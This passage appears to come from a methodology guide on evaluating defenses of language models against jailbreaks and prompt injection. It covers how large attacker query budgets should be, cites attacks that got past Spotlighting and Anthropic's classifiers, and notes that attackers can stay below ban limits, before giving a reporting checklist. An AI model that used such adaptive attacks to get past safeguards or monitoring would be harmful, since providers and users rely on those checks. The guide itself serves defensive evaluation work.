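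Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't yet rely on automated attacks alone. They advise researchers who propose a defense to try to break it by hand, since they often know best where it is weak, and to make it easy for others to try.

### How large should the budget be?

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Carlini and colleagues likewise tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker. They point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials looks perfect in ordinary testing, since even a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker, however, searches for that failure on purpose. Attackers can also share a finished trigger, so one person with a large computing budget may be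 able to make the attack available to everyone else. A computing budget that seems large today may also look small once someone publishes a more efficient search.

The opposing view is that an attacker's limited resources and the risk of detection and bans belong in the threat model, the description of the attacker that a defense is meant to stop. Carlini and colleagues themselves ask for a realistic attacker when the purpose of a defense is security, and they accept limits on the number of queries as part of a threat model. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* objects to the immense computing power used in Nasr and colleagues' attacks, and treats a high number of queries as a drawback because the defender may notice them. Detection hinders even researchers. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful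 queries often got accounts suspended.

An evaluation that sets no limit on queries can count two defenses as broken even if one took far more queries to break. The search needed a median of 14 queries to get past Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the AI Security Institute used 660,000 to develop its trigger for Anthropic's classifiers. Only the longer search gives a provider that monitors traffic across requests much chance to step in.

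However, the number of queries depends on the attack as well as the defense. One algorithm needed 660,000, but a better one may need far fewer. Bans also don't stop attackers who search on their own hardware. If a developer's claim of security depends on bans, the evaluator should test the bans against an attacker who knows the rules and tries to stay below the limits.

It is usually best to test with a large query budget and publish the success rate at every number of queries. Readers who think real attackers would get only 100 queries can look up the rate at 100, whereas a test that stopped there would not show the rate at 10,000. However, an attack tuned for long runs may waste its early queries, so an evaluator who cares mainly about small budgets should tune a separate attack for them.

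### What to report

A reader can interpret a low attack success rate only if the evaluator also reports the following:

1. The attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the defense, what feedback each component returns, and any limits on queries, money or accounts. Attacks that exceed these limits may reveal important weaknesses, but they don't refute the developer's claim.
2. The exact models, instructions and thresholds in the pipeline, and how often it refuses harmless requests with these settings. If possible, the developer should publish the code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the image defenses they tested in 2018 as they spent evaluating them.
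3. Every attack that the evaluator tried, how they adapted it to the defense, and all its settings.
4. The number of queries, including those for training and tuning the attack, along with the number of separate runs and the success rate as the budget grows.
5. The success rate of the same attacks on the undefended model, with individual components switched off, and on any planted weaknesses.
6. The judge and its threshold, how many flagged and unflagged answers people checked, and the success rate before and after correction.
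7. The number of goals, and the share of them that at least one attack achieved. If an attack achieves none of 50 goals, its true success rate on similar goals could still be as high as 6%.

The conclusion should then name the attacks and the budget. Such a test can support the claim that "none of these five attacks achieved more than 3 of 100 goals within 10,000 queries," but not that "the defense is robust."
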